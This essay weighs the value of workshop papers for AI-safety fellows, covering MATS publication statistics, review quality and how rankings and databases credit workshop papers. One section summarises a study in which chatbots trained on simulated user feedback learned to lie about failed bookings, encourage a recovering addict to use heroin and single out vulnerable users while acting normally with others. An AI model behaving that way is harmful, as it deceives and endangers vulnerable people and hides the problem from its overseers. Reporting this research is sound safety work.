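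This is a good defence, but it depends on how much feedback authors get. The 2024 interpretability workshop had two one-hour poster sessions for 93 papers. Presenting in one session gave an author time for perhaps half a dozen conversations. For a fellow whose only regular critic has been one mentor, questions from six specialists about why a probe works could be worth the trip. But an hour is short, and a virtual poster will usually attract fewer people.

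Written reviews have become less dependable. In 2024 nearly every review at the interpretability workshop read as human-written. In 2026 Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the whole text in 17%. Some of those reviewers may have written their own notes and asked a model to polish them, and Pangram is less precise on short texts. But an author who waits five weeks for a review written by a chatbot has wasted that time, since they could have asked the chatbot themselves.

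Machine-written reviews may also score papers too high. The chairs found 24 heavily machine-written papers that had each received at least one clearly human review and one clearly machine-written one. The machine-written reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average. The size of the gap is uncertain with only 24 papers, but a review that is too favorable makes both the decision and the feedback worse.

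So the organisers' view is more convincing for a small workshop whose reviewers know the subject. Before submitting, a fellow can check who is organising the workshop, how many submissions it received last time, and whether it bans machine-written reviews, as at least one NeurIPS 2026 workshop does. These details are a better guide to the likely feedback than the acceptance rate is.

The fellow should go through the reviews with the mentor whether or not the paper was accepted. If a reviewer asks whether false statements in the dataset were longer than true ones, the team must check this before it writes a longer paper. The team learns nothing new about its work from an acceptance with three vague compliments.

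The interpretability chairs have suggested publishing the names on every submission after review, including rejected ones, so that people think harder before sending in work they haven't checked. ICLR already does this for its main track. The change would probably discourage careless papers, but it would also make workshops riskier for beginners. It would discourage a nervous fellow from submitting an honest, half-finished result, which is the kind of work workshops are supposed to encourage.

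## What have safety fellowships produced through workshops?

MATS fellows have co-authored more than 160 papers, but the total doesn't show how many were workshop papers. Roughly 70% of fellows from the 2024 and 2025 cohorts seem to have published since the program. One project from summer 2024 appeared at both a NeurIPS workshop and ICLR's main track, and comparing its versions gives some idea of how much the workshop contributed.

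### What MATS counts

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment post, attributes more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations to 446 fellows over four years. Another MATS post for the same round gives higher totals of over 500 researchers since late 2021, 160 papers and 7,800 citations. Neither post counts workshop papers separately from other papers.

That is about one paper for every three fellows, but the ratio means little because it counts all papers equally, and a fellow's share of a paper varies so much. MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023. The papers it lists for that cohort include a benchmark of dangerous knowledge with 57 authors, only one of whom MATS names as a fellow, and a study by one fellow and Neel Nanda of how language models compensate for damaged components.

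Citations are even more uneven. Two papers from the summer 2023 cohort have nearly 2,000 between them, a large share of the whole program's total. MATS also reports an h-index of 40, meaning that 40 of its papers have at least 40 citations each. That is a good record for a program that takes people with no experience in AI safety, but those papers are the most cited quarter, and a fellow's four-page workshop paper is probably not among them.

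The pages for individual cohorts give more detail, though not about venues. From the summer 2024 cohort, which had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, MATS highlights a study of manipulation by language models and a paper on debate between AI systems. MATS says the study was accepted to "NeurIPS workshops". The debate paper won a best paper award at ICML 2024.

The debate paper can't have started in the summer 2024 cohort, because ICML accepted its main-track papers months before it met in July 2024. It appears to be a paper that MATS also lists under summer 2023, with Dan Valentine and John Hughes as the fellows. Valentine is also on the summer 2024 page for a different paper, which may explain the mix-up. Anyone adding up awards across the cohort pages could count this one twice. The dates beside the papers don't help identify the right cohort, since work from the summer 2023 cohort is dated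 August 2026.

Counting fellowship papers from workshop records is no easier. The program for the first SoLaR workshop, by Anwar and colleagues, lists each paper's authors but not the fellowship that paid them. Counting LASR Labs' papers would pose a similar problem, because its teams can finish with a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper, and a total would mix all three.

### How many fellows go on to publish?

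The most detailed figures are in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's application and alumni data. It is on a separate site from MATS's own and seems to be partly machine-generated. The overview page, *MATS fellow selection*, is dated 10 May 2026. The numbers are plausible, but it isn't clear that MATS has checked or endorsed them.

The analysis labels each cohort with a number, such as 6.0 for summer 2024, and appears to use 6.1 for the extension. It counts each person once, under the last phase they took part in. If 6.1 is the extension, the figures compare fellows who left after the main program with those who stayed on.

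| Cohort | Published, no extension | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2025 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

The table omits the next cohort, 9.0, because its fellows had only had about six months to publish. By then, 12 of the 87 (14%) had published. A program that evaluated a cohort after six months would therefore find that few fellows had published, even if most did so later.

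These percentages are probably a little high. The summer 2024 rows cover 75 people, while MATS gives the cohort's size as about 90. If the 15 missing people published nothing, the share for that cohort falls from 76% to 63%.

A bigger problem is that the analysis counts any publication after the program, regardless of topic. A fellow who abandoned a project in August, joined a company in October and co-authored a paper there the next year would count as a success. The table therefore shows how many fellows went on to publish rather than how many ten-week projects became papers.

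A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 comes closer to separating types of paper. In the analysis's breakdown of the survey, 64% of 106 respondents said they had published something since MATS, and 33% said they had a paper at a "top-tier" conference. That works out to 68 and 35 people, respectively.

Some of the other 33 published people surely have workshop papers, but others may have only a preprint or a journal article, and people with a top-tier paper may have a workshop paper too. The respondents also decided for themselves what to report, and "top-tier" is a loose term. On one funding page for AI safety hackathons, the organisers claimed three publications at top-tier venues, but a reader pointed out that two of them seemed to be workshop papers at NeurIPS and ICLR.

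MATS is large, and most of its fellows get months of extra funding, so the proportions at ERA, Pivotal or LASR Labs could be quite different.

### A summer project that reached ICLR

The manipulation study began in the summer 2024 cohort. The team's forum post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describes it as work from both MATS 6.0 and 6.1, so it apparently took both the ten-week program and the extension.

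Six people wrote the paper. Marcus Williams of MATS and Micah Carroll of UC Berkeley were equal first authors, and Anca Dragan, also of Berkeley, was the last author. MATS funded Williams and Constantin Weisser, while Carroll had a separate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. The team also had access to two computing clusters and free credits from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the project was well supported for a fellowship.

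Companies normally train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but they might prefer ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up, because these are free and plentiful. The team wanted to know what a chatbot would learn if some users gave good ratings to bad answers.

The experiments used simulated users. There were four settings:

- a chatbot therapist talking to people with problems such as addiction
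- a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed
- an adviser for people considering something harmful for the first time
- a chatbot answering political questions

The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 130,000 opening situations. In each round of training, a small language model acted as the chatbot in thousands of conversations, and another model scored its answers from the user's point of view. The team treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the chatbot on those labels, and then repeated the process with the new version.

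Harmful behavior appeared in all four settings. The booking assistant told users it had made reservations when the tool had returned an error. The AI therapist encouraged a chef who had given up heroin to take a small dose before a critic's visit. The final paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), reports that the chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of users. It behaved normally with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to notice.

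The obvious defences worked badly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. The team also tried using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

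In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. The team attributes this to some slightly bad answers that weren't bad enough to remove and kept getting higher ratings than good ones. The chatbot learned from these answers to give even worse ones.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The team had Claude write the vulnerable users' situations to imply they were gullible, and real gullible users may be harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users need to reward harmful answers for the result to matter. This is a convincing warning, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a real product.

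### What the workshop added

The workshop version, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), appeared at SoLaR during NeurIPS 2024. It may also have appeared at a second workshop, since MATS's page uses the plural "workshops", but only SoLaR can be identified.

SoLaR's deadline was 14 September 2024. Williams (2024) posted the full paper online on 4 November and revised it on 20 November and 22 February 2025. By the second revision, ICLR had accepted it for its main track.

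The team probably submitted to ICLR before the workshop took place. ICLR's deadline for its 2026 conference was 24 September 2025. If the 2025 conference had a similar timetable, the team submitted the full paper within a few weeks of the workshop paper and more than two months before the workshop. In that case, the team sent the same research to two venues at nearly the same time, which the rules on non-archival workshops allow, rather than presenting early work, collecting comments and then expanding it.

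The workshop and ICLR abstracts differ. In the workshop abstract, the team wrote that training on user feedback "reliably leads to" manipulation in practical settings, without mentioning that the users were simulated. The title had an asterisk after "User", presumably for that reason. The ICLR abstract mentions simulated user feedback in its first sentence about the study and limits the findings to "our settings". It also adds the 2% result and the attempt at safety training. The findings were called "a cautionary tale" in the workshop version and "a case study" in the final version.

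Most of these changes seem to have come before the workshop. In an early version of the full paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) already mention simulated users. Adhyyan Narang had also moved from fifth author to third. The forum post, which people were linking to by 12 November, has the final, more cautious title.

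Conversations at the poster therefore can't explain the publicly visible changes, but SoLaR's written reviews might, since they probably arrived in October. The February revision could include improvements prompted by the workshop, by ICLR's reviewers or by the team's own rethinking. The team also presented the work to people interested in socially responsible language models four months before ICLR, which has some value even if the conversations there didn't change the paper.

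### Projects that took other routes

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is a useful comparison, though a tentative one. ML Anthology's list of Neel Nanda's publications places it in the main conference of ICLR 2026. MATS lists two of its seven authors, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, as winter 2025 fellows.

It isn't certain that the paper came out of their fellowship, or that they never showed it at a workshop. If it did come out of the fellowship, the team had about six months between the end of the winter 2025 research phase in March and ICLR's deadline. A team that skips the workshop still needs funding for those months, and a MATS extension would cover them almost exactly.

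One alignment researcher spent nine weeks on a forum post, then commented that the post was not quite good enough to publish or pursue further but might develop into a workshop paper. The researcher estimated that another group's post had taken 24 person-weeks (four people working half-time for twelve weeks).

The first of those posts took about as long as a fellow has for research in a ten-week program. The manipulation study took much more work. If Williams and Weisser both worked full time through the main program, they put in a combined 20 person-weeks before the extension began, and they had four co-authors. A single fellow's summer results are closer in scale to that first post.

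Fellows can also finish a paper without a large team. Kai Fronsdal, a summer 2024 fellow, and David Lindner wrote a set of tests for whether AI agents can reason about themselves and change their own setup. Another fellow from the same cohort worked with 22 co-authors on a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on machine learning research. A fellow who joins a project of that size may have a better paper after ten weeks, but will have much less say in its topic.

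### Is a workshop deadline a good goal?

Fellows have good reasons to aim for some kind of paper. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, fellows named their publication record as a career obstacle more often than anything else. The number naming it had fallen over the course of the program, whereas it had risen during the previous one. MATS thought the later fellows had concentrated on one publishable project, while some of the earlier ones had kept changing direction or worked on things they couldn't publish.

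This partly supports setting deadlines. A fellow who has promised to submit something on 29 August can't start a new project on 1 August. But a promise to a mentor works just as well. The winter 2023–24 figures also cover publications in general.

Mentors in that program mostly had larger ambitions for their fellows than a workshop paper. MATS asked them what each fellow could achieve in the next year if the fellow wanted to, and they thought that 43 of 56 could get a first-author paper into a top conference. A mentor who believes this could reasonably see a workshop deadline in the tenth week as a distraction from the conference paper.

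The mentors may have been too optimistic. In the unsigned analysis, 33 of the 51 people covered from that cohort had a publication of any kind by May 2026, more than two years after the program. This doesn't mean the mentors' forecast failed, because they were judging ability and some fellows will have chosen other work. But a plan that depends on a main-track paper next year will leave many fellows without a paper.

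MATS has also acknowledged how little fits into the main program. Fewer mentors than expected found that their fellows had advanced the mentors' own research agendas, which MATS attributed to first-time mentors hoping for more than is possible in ten weeks. One staff member said fellows were extremely short of time during the research phase. MATS expected fellows to turn their projects into publications during the extension, which is sensible but only helps the fellows who get one.

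I think the case for a workshop deadline is stronger for the others, because in all four cohorts they were less likely to publish.

Alumni also value the skills and connections they gained through MATS. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents said it improved their research or technical skills, and 24 mentioned professional connections. According to the analysis's commentary, alumni named skills less often than connections, but its table shows the opposite, which is another reason to use its tables and be wary of its conclusions.

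### Would they have published anyway?

Fellowships choose people who are likely to publish a fair amount without any help, so a high publication rate doesn't show that the program caused it. MATS, for example, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made around 120 offers.

The unsigned analysis tested how well application data predicted which fellows would publish. For four cohorts, its models scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with a score of 0.75 would rank a fellow who published above one who didn't three times out of four. The strongest single predictor in the two newest cohorts was the reviewers' score for the applicant's earlier publications.

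The real predictive power is probably lower, because each model was tested on the same small group of people used to build it. For summer 2024, plausible scores range from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.88. But the basic finding is hardly surprising, since people who have published before know how to do it and usually want to publish again.

Selection also affects the comparison between extension fellows and the rest. Of the extension fellows, 75% published, compared with 59% of the others, but MATS admits people to the extension based partly on their mentor's endorsement and the quality of their work so far. A fellow with a promising result in week ten is more likely to apply, get in and publish. The extra months surely help, as they seem to have done for the manipulation study, but their effect is smaller than the 16-point gap.

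A fairer test would compare the papers of people who got offers with those of people on the waiting list. MATS waitlisted about 63 applicants for summer 2026, and many of them must have been nearly as strong as those who got offers. Comparing the two groups in 2028, leaving out anyone who joined later or went to a similar program, would give a much better estimate of what the fellowship adds.

Failed projects are harder to see because cohort pages list papers, not projects that were abandoned when an effect disappeared. Negative results are sometimes published. The summer 2024 list includes a study that found image-based attacks on one AI model rarely work on another, but it had 15 authors and covered more than 40 models. A fellow working alone who tried the same attack on two models and found no effect would have had a hard time turning that result into a paper.

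The manipulation study is also a success, which is why so much information about it is available. MATS highlighted it as one of two pieces of research from about 90 fellows' work, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. The program's page understates the result by mentioning the workshops but not the ICLR paper.

MATS could fill much of this gap with little effort. At its summer 2025 symposium, every fellow's project was on a poster, presumably including the ones that hadn't worked. MATS could list those posters and record, a year later, whether each project had led to a workshop paper, a main-track paper, a forum post or nothing. The list would show how many ten-week projects reach a workshop and how many go no further.

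## Do workshop papers count as credit for students and academics?

A non-archival workshop paper counts for almost nothing in the rankings and databases that universities use, but it can still help a fellow a lot. A professor reading a doctoral application may take the paper as evidence that the applicant can finish a research project, and the fellow may meet a future supervisor or employer while presenting the poster. Both benefits are largest for people with little else on their CV, so the same paper can hardly matter to a professor who co-authored it.

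The rankings and databases publish their rules, but admissions committees and employers rarely publish how they treat workshop papers, so the evidence about admissions and hiring is much weaker. Applicants mostly rely on advice from individual professors and researchers, who may know only their own department's habits.

### Rankings and databases

Workshop papers don't count in CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments, mainly for people choosing where to do a doctorate. It uses "faculty publications at selective conferences", and its machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to *FAQ Computer Science Rankings*, only the top conferences in each area count, and a paper must have at least six pages. A four-page workshop paper would therefore be too short even if workshops were included.

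When CSRankings counts a paper, it splits one point equally among the authors. It credits only the shares of full-time, tenure-track faculty who can supervise computer science doctorates on their own. Suppose a professor, a doctoral student and two fellows publish the paper on detecting false statements in ICML's main track. The professor's department gets 0.25 points, and the other 0.75 points are not awarded. The department gets no points for the workshop version.

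Even 0.25 points barely changes a department's score. CSRankings adds 1 to the department's points in each area, multiplies the results together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of areas. If a department goes from 40 points in machine learning to 40.25, that factor rises by 0.6%. Across 20 areas, the overall score rises by about 0.03%, so the ranking gives a professor very little reason to refuse to help with a workshop paper.

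A score of zero also doesn't mean a paper is bad. Cryptography Engineering's *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) complained that researchers got "zero credit" for publishing anywhere except the listed conferences. At the time, CSRankings allowed only three conferences per field, which left out NDSS, a conference that many security researchers respect. CSRankings now shows NDSS under computer security, but separately from the other three.

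CSRankings doesn't count papers in *Nature* either, because its data source leaves out general science journals. The *Nature* article about Sakana AI's paper-writing system would earn no points, just like the workshop paper the team withdrew. Fournier-Viger points out in *Some shortcomings of CSRankings* that the ranking leaves out all journals, although several countries value them more than conferences. A fellow who chose TMLR over a workshop would have a journal publication, but the professor's department would still get no points in CSRankings.

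The data come from dblp, a free bibliography of computer science research. dblp puts peer-reviewed conference and workshop papers in one category because its staff find it hard or even impossible to separate the two. It puts contributions to informal workshops in another category, "Informal and Other Publications", along with most preprints. According to dblp, authors can usually still republish work in this second category in a peer-reviewed journal or proceedings.

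Non-archival papers, almost by definition, don't earn full formal credit. A fellow can't reasonably expect both that credit for the August version and the right to publish the same results in ICML's proceedings the following year, because a university would then count the same work twice.

Many non-archival workshop papers have no dblp entry of their own. dblp's criteria for venues include a regular publishing history, an established publisher or professional society, permanent identifiers for papers, and papers that will still be available in 25 years. A workshop that changes its name, organisers and conference from year to year will struggle to meet most of these criteria.

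A few NeurIPS workshops used to publish their own proceedings. dblp's *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS)* lists eight volumes from workshops and one-off symposia between 2008 and 2023, including one on brain imaging in 2014 and one on crowdsourcing in 2020. NeurIPS hosted hundreds of workshops in those years, so published volumes were rare even before the current rule made all workshops non-archival.

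A fellow who posts the paper on arXiv will probably get a dblp entry anyway. By default, dblp labels arXiv papers as informal publications, and it never merges them with later versions of the same work. The entry therefore shows that the fellow posted a preprint, but not whether a workshop accepted it.

Google Scholar covers preprints, theses and technical reports as well as journals and proceedings, so it can usually find a workshop paper that has a public copy. Citations to the paper then appear on the author's profile and can raise their h-index, one of the few metrics a workshop paper can affect. Google Scholar can't find a copy if the workshop keeps its accepted papers private and the authors don't post their own.

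Google also publishes a ranking of journals and conferences called Scholar Metrics. The only conferences it includes are selected ones in computer science, and it leaves out any publication with fewer than 100 articles between 2020 and 2024. The Mechanistic Interpretability workshop had only one edition in that period and would have fallen just short of the 100-article minimum even if Google had selected it.

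### National lists

Some countries have official or semi-official lists that universities use to judge where their staff publish. CORE is a ranking of computing conferences that began in Australia and New Zealand and now has an international version called ICORE. In ICORE, a conference's rank applies only to full papers in the main track, not to short papers or "satellite events", so a paper at an ICML workshop gets no benefit from ICML's rank.

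A workshop would also have trouble getting a rank of its own. ICORE requires at least three editions with ten or more full papers each, a dblp page with five years of data, and five years of papers in Scopus, a commercial research database. The Mechanistic Interpretability workshop has had three editions with enough papers, but it can't meet the other conditions because it began in 2024 and has no proceedings for Scopus to index.

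Universities in China often refer to a list from the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computing. The *CCF Recommended List of International Conferences and Periodicals* (2019) sorts venues in ten fields into classes A, B and C. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a guide to the listed conferences in software engineering and AI, places NeurIPS and ICML in class A.

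The preface to an older (2013) edition of the China Computer Federation's *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录* limits conference papers to full or regular papers and excludes short papers, posters and demonstrations. Under that rule, a four-page workshop paper would be excluded because of its format, even if the workshop counted as part of the conference.

The China Computer Federation (CCF) does rank some workshops by name. Its *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录* (2022) puts HotNets, a workshop on computer networks, in class C and NOSSDAV, a workshop on digital audio and video, in class B. Both are established meetings with published papers. So a fellow doesn't lose credit just because a venue is called a workshop, and a Chinese student with an archival workshop paper can look up that workshop before assuming the paper is worthless.

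Individual universities add their own rules. Sun Yat-sen University's *研究生学术科技竞赛列表（重点推荐列表）（2026年3月修订稿）* (2026) lists the competitions that can earn graduate students extra points. It includes competitions at class A or B conferences but excludes those at workshops. This rule doesn't cover papers, but it would matter to a student who won a red-teaming contest at a NeurIPS workshop.

Brazil's national ranking, Qualis, gives some workshops partial credit. A copy on the website of LIMOS, a French computing laboratory, lists the networking conference AINA at grade A3 and its workshops at B3, several grades lower. This seems fairer to archival workshops than ignoring them, but such a ranking is little help to a workshop with no published papers to grade.

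In the UK's last national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF) of 2021, panels of academics graded selected work for originality, significance and rigour, and weren't allowed to consider journal rankings. Departments submitted an average of 2.5 pieces of work for each full-time researcher. With so few places, a department would rarely have a reason to submit a four-page workshop paper, especially if a longer version of the same work existed.

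### Would ICML itself count the paper?

ICML's requirements for reviewers help show what it treats as a publication. In 2026, it required reviewers to have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed conference or journal papers at related venues. Its fifteen examples of such venues included NeurIPS, TMLR and ACL, but no workshops. The list isn't meant to be complete, and ICML doesn't explicitly exclude workshops, but a non-archival workshop paper isn't a conference or journal paper in the usual sense.

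A fellow who had written only three workshop papers would therefore almost certainly not qualify as a reviewer. ICML requires each main-track submission to have an author who agrees to review, but exempts papers whose authors are all unqualified. Three fellows with only workshop papers could therefore submit to ICML without reviewing. If they added their professor as an author, the professor would normally have to review five or six submissions.

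The rule is meant to find people who understand peer review, so it isn't evidence of what ICML thinks of workshop research. ICML also wants reviewers to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student, though its chairs can relax the criteria if they need more people. Workshops require much less of reviewers, so a fellow's first workshop paper may be enough to get them invited to review for the next one. Reviewing is good practice and a small addition to a CV.

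The table below shows what different versions of the same project would be worth, assuming one of the four authors is a professor and the others are students or fellows.

| Version of the project | CSRankings points for the professor's department | Type in dblp | One of the two papers ICML asks reviewers for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pages at a non-archival workshop | 0 | Informal, if it appears at all | Almost certainly not |
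| arXiv preprint | 0 | Informal | No |
| Eight pages in BlackboxNLP's proceedings | 0 | Conference and workshop paper | Unclear |
| TMLR paper | 0 | Journal article | Yes |
| ICML main-track paper | 0.25 | Conference and workshop paper | Yes |

dblp gives an archival workshop paper the same label as a main-track paper, but CSRankings doesn't count it (see the BlackboxNLP row). Authors who give up the right to republish in exchange for formal credit may want to check first that the system their university uses gives that credit.

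### Doctoral applications

A workshop paper is some evidence that an undergraduate can work on an unsolved problem and write up the results, while grades are evidence that they can learn known material. If an applicant has no other research, a professor learns a lot about them from the paper, even though most workshops accept about two thirds of submissions.

Acceptance probably matters less than the paper. A busy professor can read four pages, and a specialist can tell fairly quickly whether the authors compared their probe with a sensible baseline. The professor will also want to know what the applicant did. A second author who ran every experiment is in a better position than a first author who can't explain the dataset, but readers can't tell this from the list of authors, so the applicant and the mentor have to explain who did what.

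A careful recommendation letter from a mentor is usually worth more to a fellow than a workshop acceptance. After ten weeks of weekly meetings, the mentor can describe how the fellow reacted when the first experiment failed, which a paper would not show. Writing the paper still helps, since it gives the mentor a finished argument to comment on.

Workshops have a timing advantage for summer fellows applying to doctoral programs. Many American computer science departments close their doctoral applications in the first half of December. A fellow who finishes on 24 August can have a NeurIPS workshop decision by 29 September, more than two months before those deadlines. If the same fellow submits to ICLR's main track in September, the decision comes on 16 December, after many applications have closed. A TMLR paper submitted on 29 August would get a decision around 4 December at the 2024 median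 speed, leaving little time before the deadlines.

For that group, the workshop paper is probably the only peer-reviewed acceptance they can list in time. Winter fellows can also submit to the NeurIPS main track in May and normally hear back by the end of September, so a workshop paper gives them less of a time advantage.

Authors can still list a main-track submission on an application as "under review", but they should be careful about naming the conference because ICML bans advertising submissions. Naming it on a private application form is unlikely to break the ban, though naming it on a personal website might. Writing only "under review", with a link to the preprint, avoids that risk.

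The value of another workshop paper falls quickly as an author's publication record grows. For a final-year doctoral student with three main-track papers and one workshop paper, a second workshop paper adds almost nothing to the evidence that the student can do research. The two weeks it takes to write might be better spent on the thesis or on a stronger main-track submission.

Changing fields is an exception. If a student's earlier papers were about recognising objects in photographs and the student now wants to work on AI safety, one workshop paper on detecting deception would give evidence of that interest beyond a cover letter. The same applies to physicists and engineers who enter safety fellowships. They can already prove that they finish projects, so the paper is useful to them because of its subject.

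### Fellowships, jobs and theses

AI safety fellowships don't generally require a publication, but one could help at MATS. Reviewers there score applicants' earlier papers, according to the unsigned analysis of MATS alumni data. The analysis doesn't separate workshop papers from others, so it's impossible to tell how much a workshop paper would help.

A summer workshop acceptance comes too late to help with the MATS extension, but the workshop draft could easily be the work that MATS reviews, which is another reason to finish it on time.

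A safety employer hiring someone to build evaluations of AI agents can look beyond the applicant's papers by reading their code, setting a work test and asking their mentor about them. A clean repository and a workshop paper explaining it are useful together, because the interviewer can ask why the team chose one comparison over another. For a mostly engineering job, an applicant might get further by improving the code than by rewriting the paper's introduction for a second workshop.

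Doctoral students can usually turn a workshop paper into part of a chapter in a thesis written as one continuous work, since it is their own research and no proceedings have published it. Some universities instead let students submit a collection of papers with an introduction, but they may require the papers to be published or accepted at particular kinds of venue, and a non-archival paper might not qualify.

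Local rules matter more than general advice. A doctoral student who joins a fellowship partway through a degree should ask the department in advance whether research done under an outside mentor can go in the thesis, and whether a non-archival paper counts towards any required number of papers. A co-authored paper may also need a statement of who did what, which is easier to write while all the authors still remember.

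### Contacts

A workshop brings together the people most likely to care about a narrow result. Hal Daumé, who works on language technology, wrote on his blog NLPers in 2016 that many people at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) attended only the workshops, though he had no statistics. If he was right, a fellow with a workshop poster could meet people who would not have seen it at the main conference.

Contacts made at workshops don't appear in any ranking, and their effects are hard to measure. The MATS alumni who valued their professional connections were describing the whole fellowship, not workshops in particular. A good conversation at a poster session can change a career, but many sessions lead to nothing beyond polite exchanges. A fellow can make a useful conversation more likely by emailing two or three people beforehand with the paper and a specific question.

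The NeurIPS workshops on 11–13 December fall around when doctoral applications close. That is late for finding out which professors to apply to, but often before those professors interview applicants. A short conversation with one of them about the probe could make an application easier to remember in January.

Formal credit can still affect who gets to have these conversations. Daumé had heard that some students, and perhaps some academics, couldn't get travel money for a non-archival workshop, though he didn't know how common this was. Where a university refuses to fund travel because the paper doesn't count, its students lose the contacts, even if nobody involved cares about rankings. Fellows whose programs pay for travel have an advantage here over many doctoral students.

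### Hiring, promotion and tenure

Academics applying for permanent posts or promotion need formal publications much more than fellows do. Departments often have views on which venues are good enough. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, for example, lists journals and conferences that the department considers acceptable for research in high-performance computing and data science. It also marks the conferences that appear in CSRankings, a ranking meant for prospective students.

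The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, has tried to discourage hiring and tenure committees from counting publications. In 2015 it advised them to judge tenure candidates on their three to five most important publications, and candidates for a first post on one or two. Committees that follow this advice have to read the papers. A workshop paper could in theory be among those selected if it had started a new line of research, but most academics will have something longer and better to offer.

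A candidate with twelve main-track papers gains little from also having ten workshop papers. Mixing the two kinds on a CV might even do some harm, since a committee member who notices may start checking everything else. In a separate list, workshop papers are harmless and can show that the candidate is active in a new area.

Organising a workshop or giving an invited talk at one earns a different kind of credit, because a committee can take either as a sign that other researchers respect the candidate. An academic might therefore benefit from a workshop without submitting a paper, but a fellow usually has no reason to attend without one.

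Academics can also present finished work at a workshop when its rules allow. A reader of Daumé's post suggested publishing wherever "looks good on your CV" and then discussing the paper at a workshop with people who share your interests. This works well for a professor, but it works for a fellow only if they already have a main-track paper.

### Why a supervisor may want to wait

Suppose the probe works by the middle of August. The fellow wants to submit four pages to a NeurIPS workshop because doctoral applications are due in December and they have no papers on their CV. For the professor, who already has sixty papers, the short version means reading a draft in the last week of August, answering emails about it in October, and perhaps paying for a flight to Sydney. It will never count in a promotion case or a ranking.

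The professor might also worry about making a weak result public too early. If the probe turns out to detect sentence length, both the professor's and the fellow's reputations suffer. Waiting for the ICML deadline in January gives the team time to check and doesn't hurt the professor, but the fellow must then either delay doctoral applications by a year or apply without an accepted paper.

Most of this assumes the mentor is an academic. Many safety mentors work at companies such as Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and CSRankings wouldn't count their papers at any venue. Their employers may care more about whether the research is useful or whether the fellow would make a good colleague. But company mentors also have limited time, and may need permission to publish results that involve their company's models.

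Supervisors do benefit from workshop papers. Specialists may find a mistake before main-track reviewers do. The draft also records what the team did, which is useful if the fellow leaves in September and can't be reached. ICML's main track requires the professor to review papers in return, but workshops usually don't. A supervisor considering the fellow as a doctoral student can assess them with little commitment by watching them write and defend a short paper.

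The difference in incentives can influence the project from the start. A supervisor who wants one large main-track paper may give each fellow a piece that makes no sense alone, such as building the dataset or running one of five comparisons. This could be the quickest way to a good paper, but after ten weeks the fellow would have nothing to submit under their own name. A fellow who needs a paper by December should say so in the first week, while the supervisor can still choose a project that produces a smaller result along the way.

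Author order causes trouble when a workshop paper becomes a longer conference paper. The fellow may be first author of the workshop paper and then leave, and a doctoral student may then spend four months on the experiments that ICML reviewers would expect. The student then has a good claim to be first author of the longer paper, but the fellow could reasonably feel that the idea and the first result were theirs. Equal first authorship, which the manipulation study used, solves this when the contributions are similar but doesn't help much when one person did three quarters of the work.

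CSRankings gives professors a small incentive to leave contributors off main-track papers, because all the authors of a paper share one point. If a professor with two coauthors adds a second fellow, the department's share falls from a third of a point to a quarter. The site splits the point to stop people from inflating their scores by adding names. The loss is tiny, and leaving out someone who contributed would be dishonest, so a decent supervisor will ignore the incentive.

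A team can avoid most of these arguments with a short written agreement, ideally made before there are any results. It should cover whether the fellow can submit a short version, who decides whether the draft is good enough, who will be first author of each version if someone else finishes the work, and who pays for the trip. The supervisor can reasonably insist on a veto over claims that the evidence doesn't support. A veto over any publication before the full paper is ready would hurt the fellow much more, and a fellow who can't accept that condition should learn about it in June.

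### How to list a workshop paper

The simplest rule is to name the workshop. Two hypothetical applicants share first authorship of the probe paper, which the Interpretability as a Science workshop accepted for a poster, and their CVs are otherwise the same.

- The first applicant writes: "Detecting False Statements with Probes. Presented at the Interpretability as a Science workshop, NeurIPS 2026. Non-archival, 4 pages."
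- The second writes: "Detecting False Statements with Probes. NeurIPS 2026."

A professor reading the first CV knows what kind of paper it is and can then judge its quality. "NeurIPS 2026" on its own normally means a paper in the main-track proceedings, which are much harder to get into. The second applicant may have meant only that the event took place at NeurIPS, but most readers in the field won't read it that way.

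A reader can easily check the claim, because the paper won't be in the proceedings, and an online copy will be four pages long and probably name the workshop. In this case the reader can rule out the main track without searching, since its papers were due on 6 May 2026 and the fellowship that produced this paper, listed two lines further up the CV, began on 1 June.

If a professor notices, the second applicant is worse off than if they had left the paper out, because the professor may wonder whether "first author" and "top of the class" are also exaggerated. Some readers won't notice, and the second applicant could gain from that. But machine learning professors read these applications, and they know the NeurIPS calendar well.

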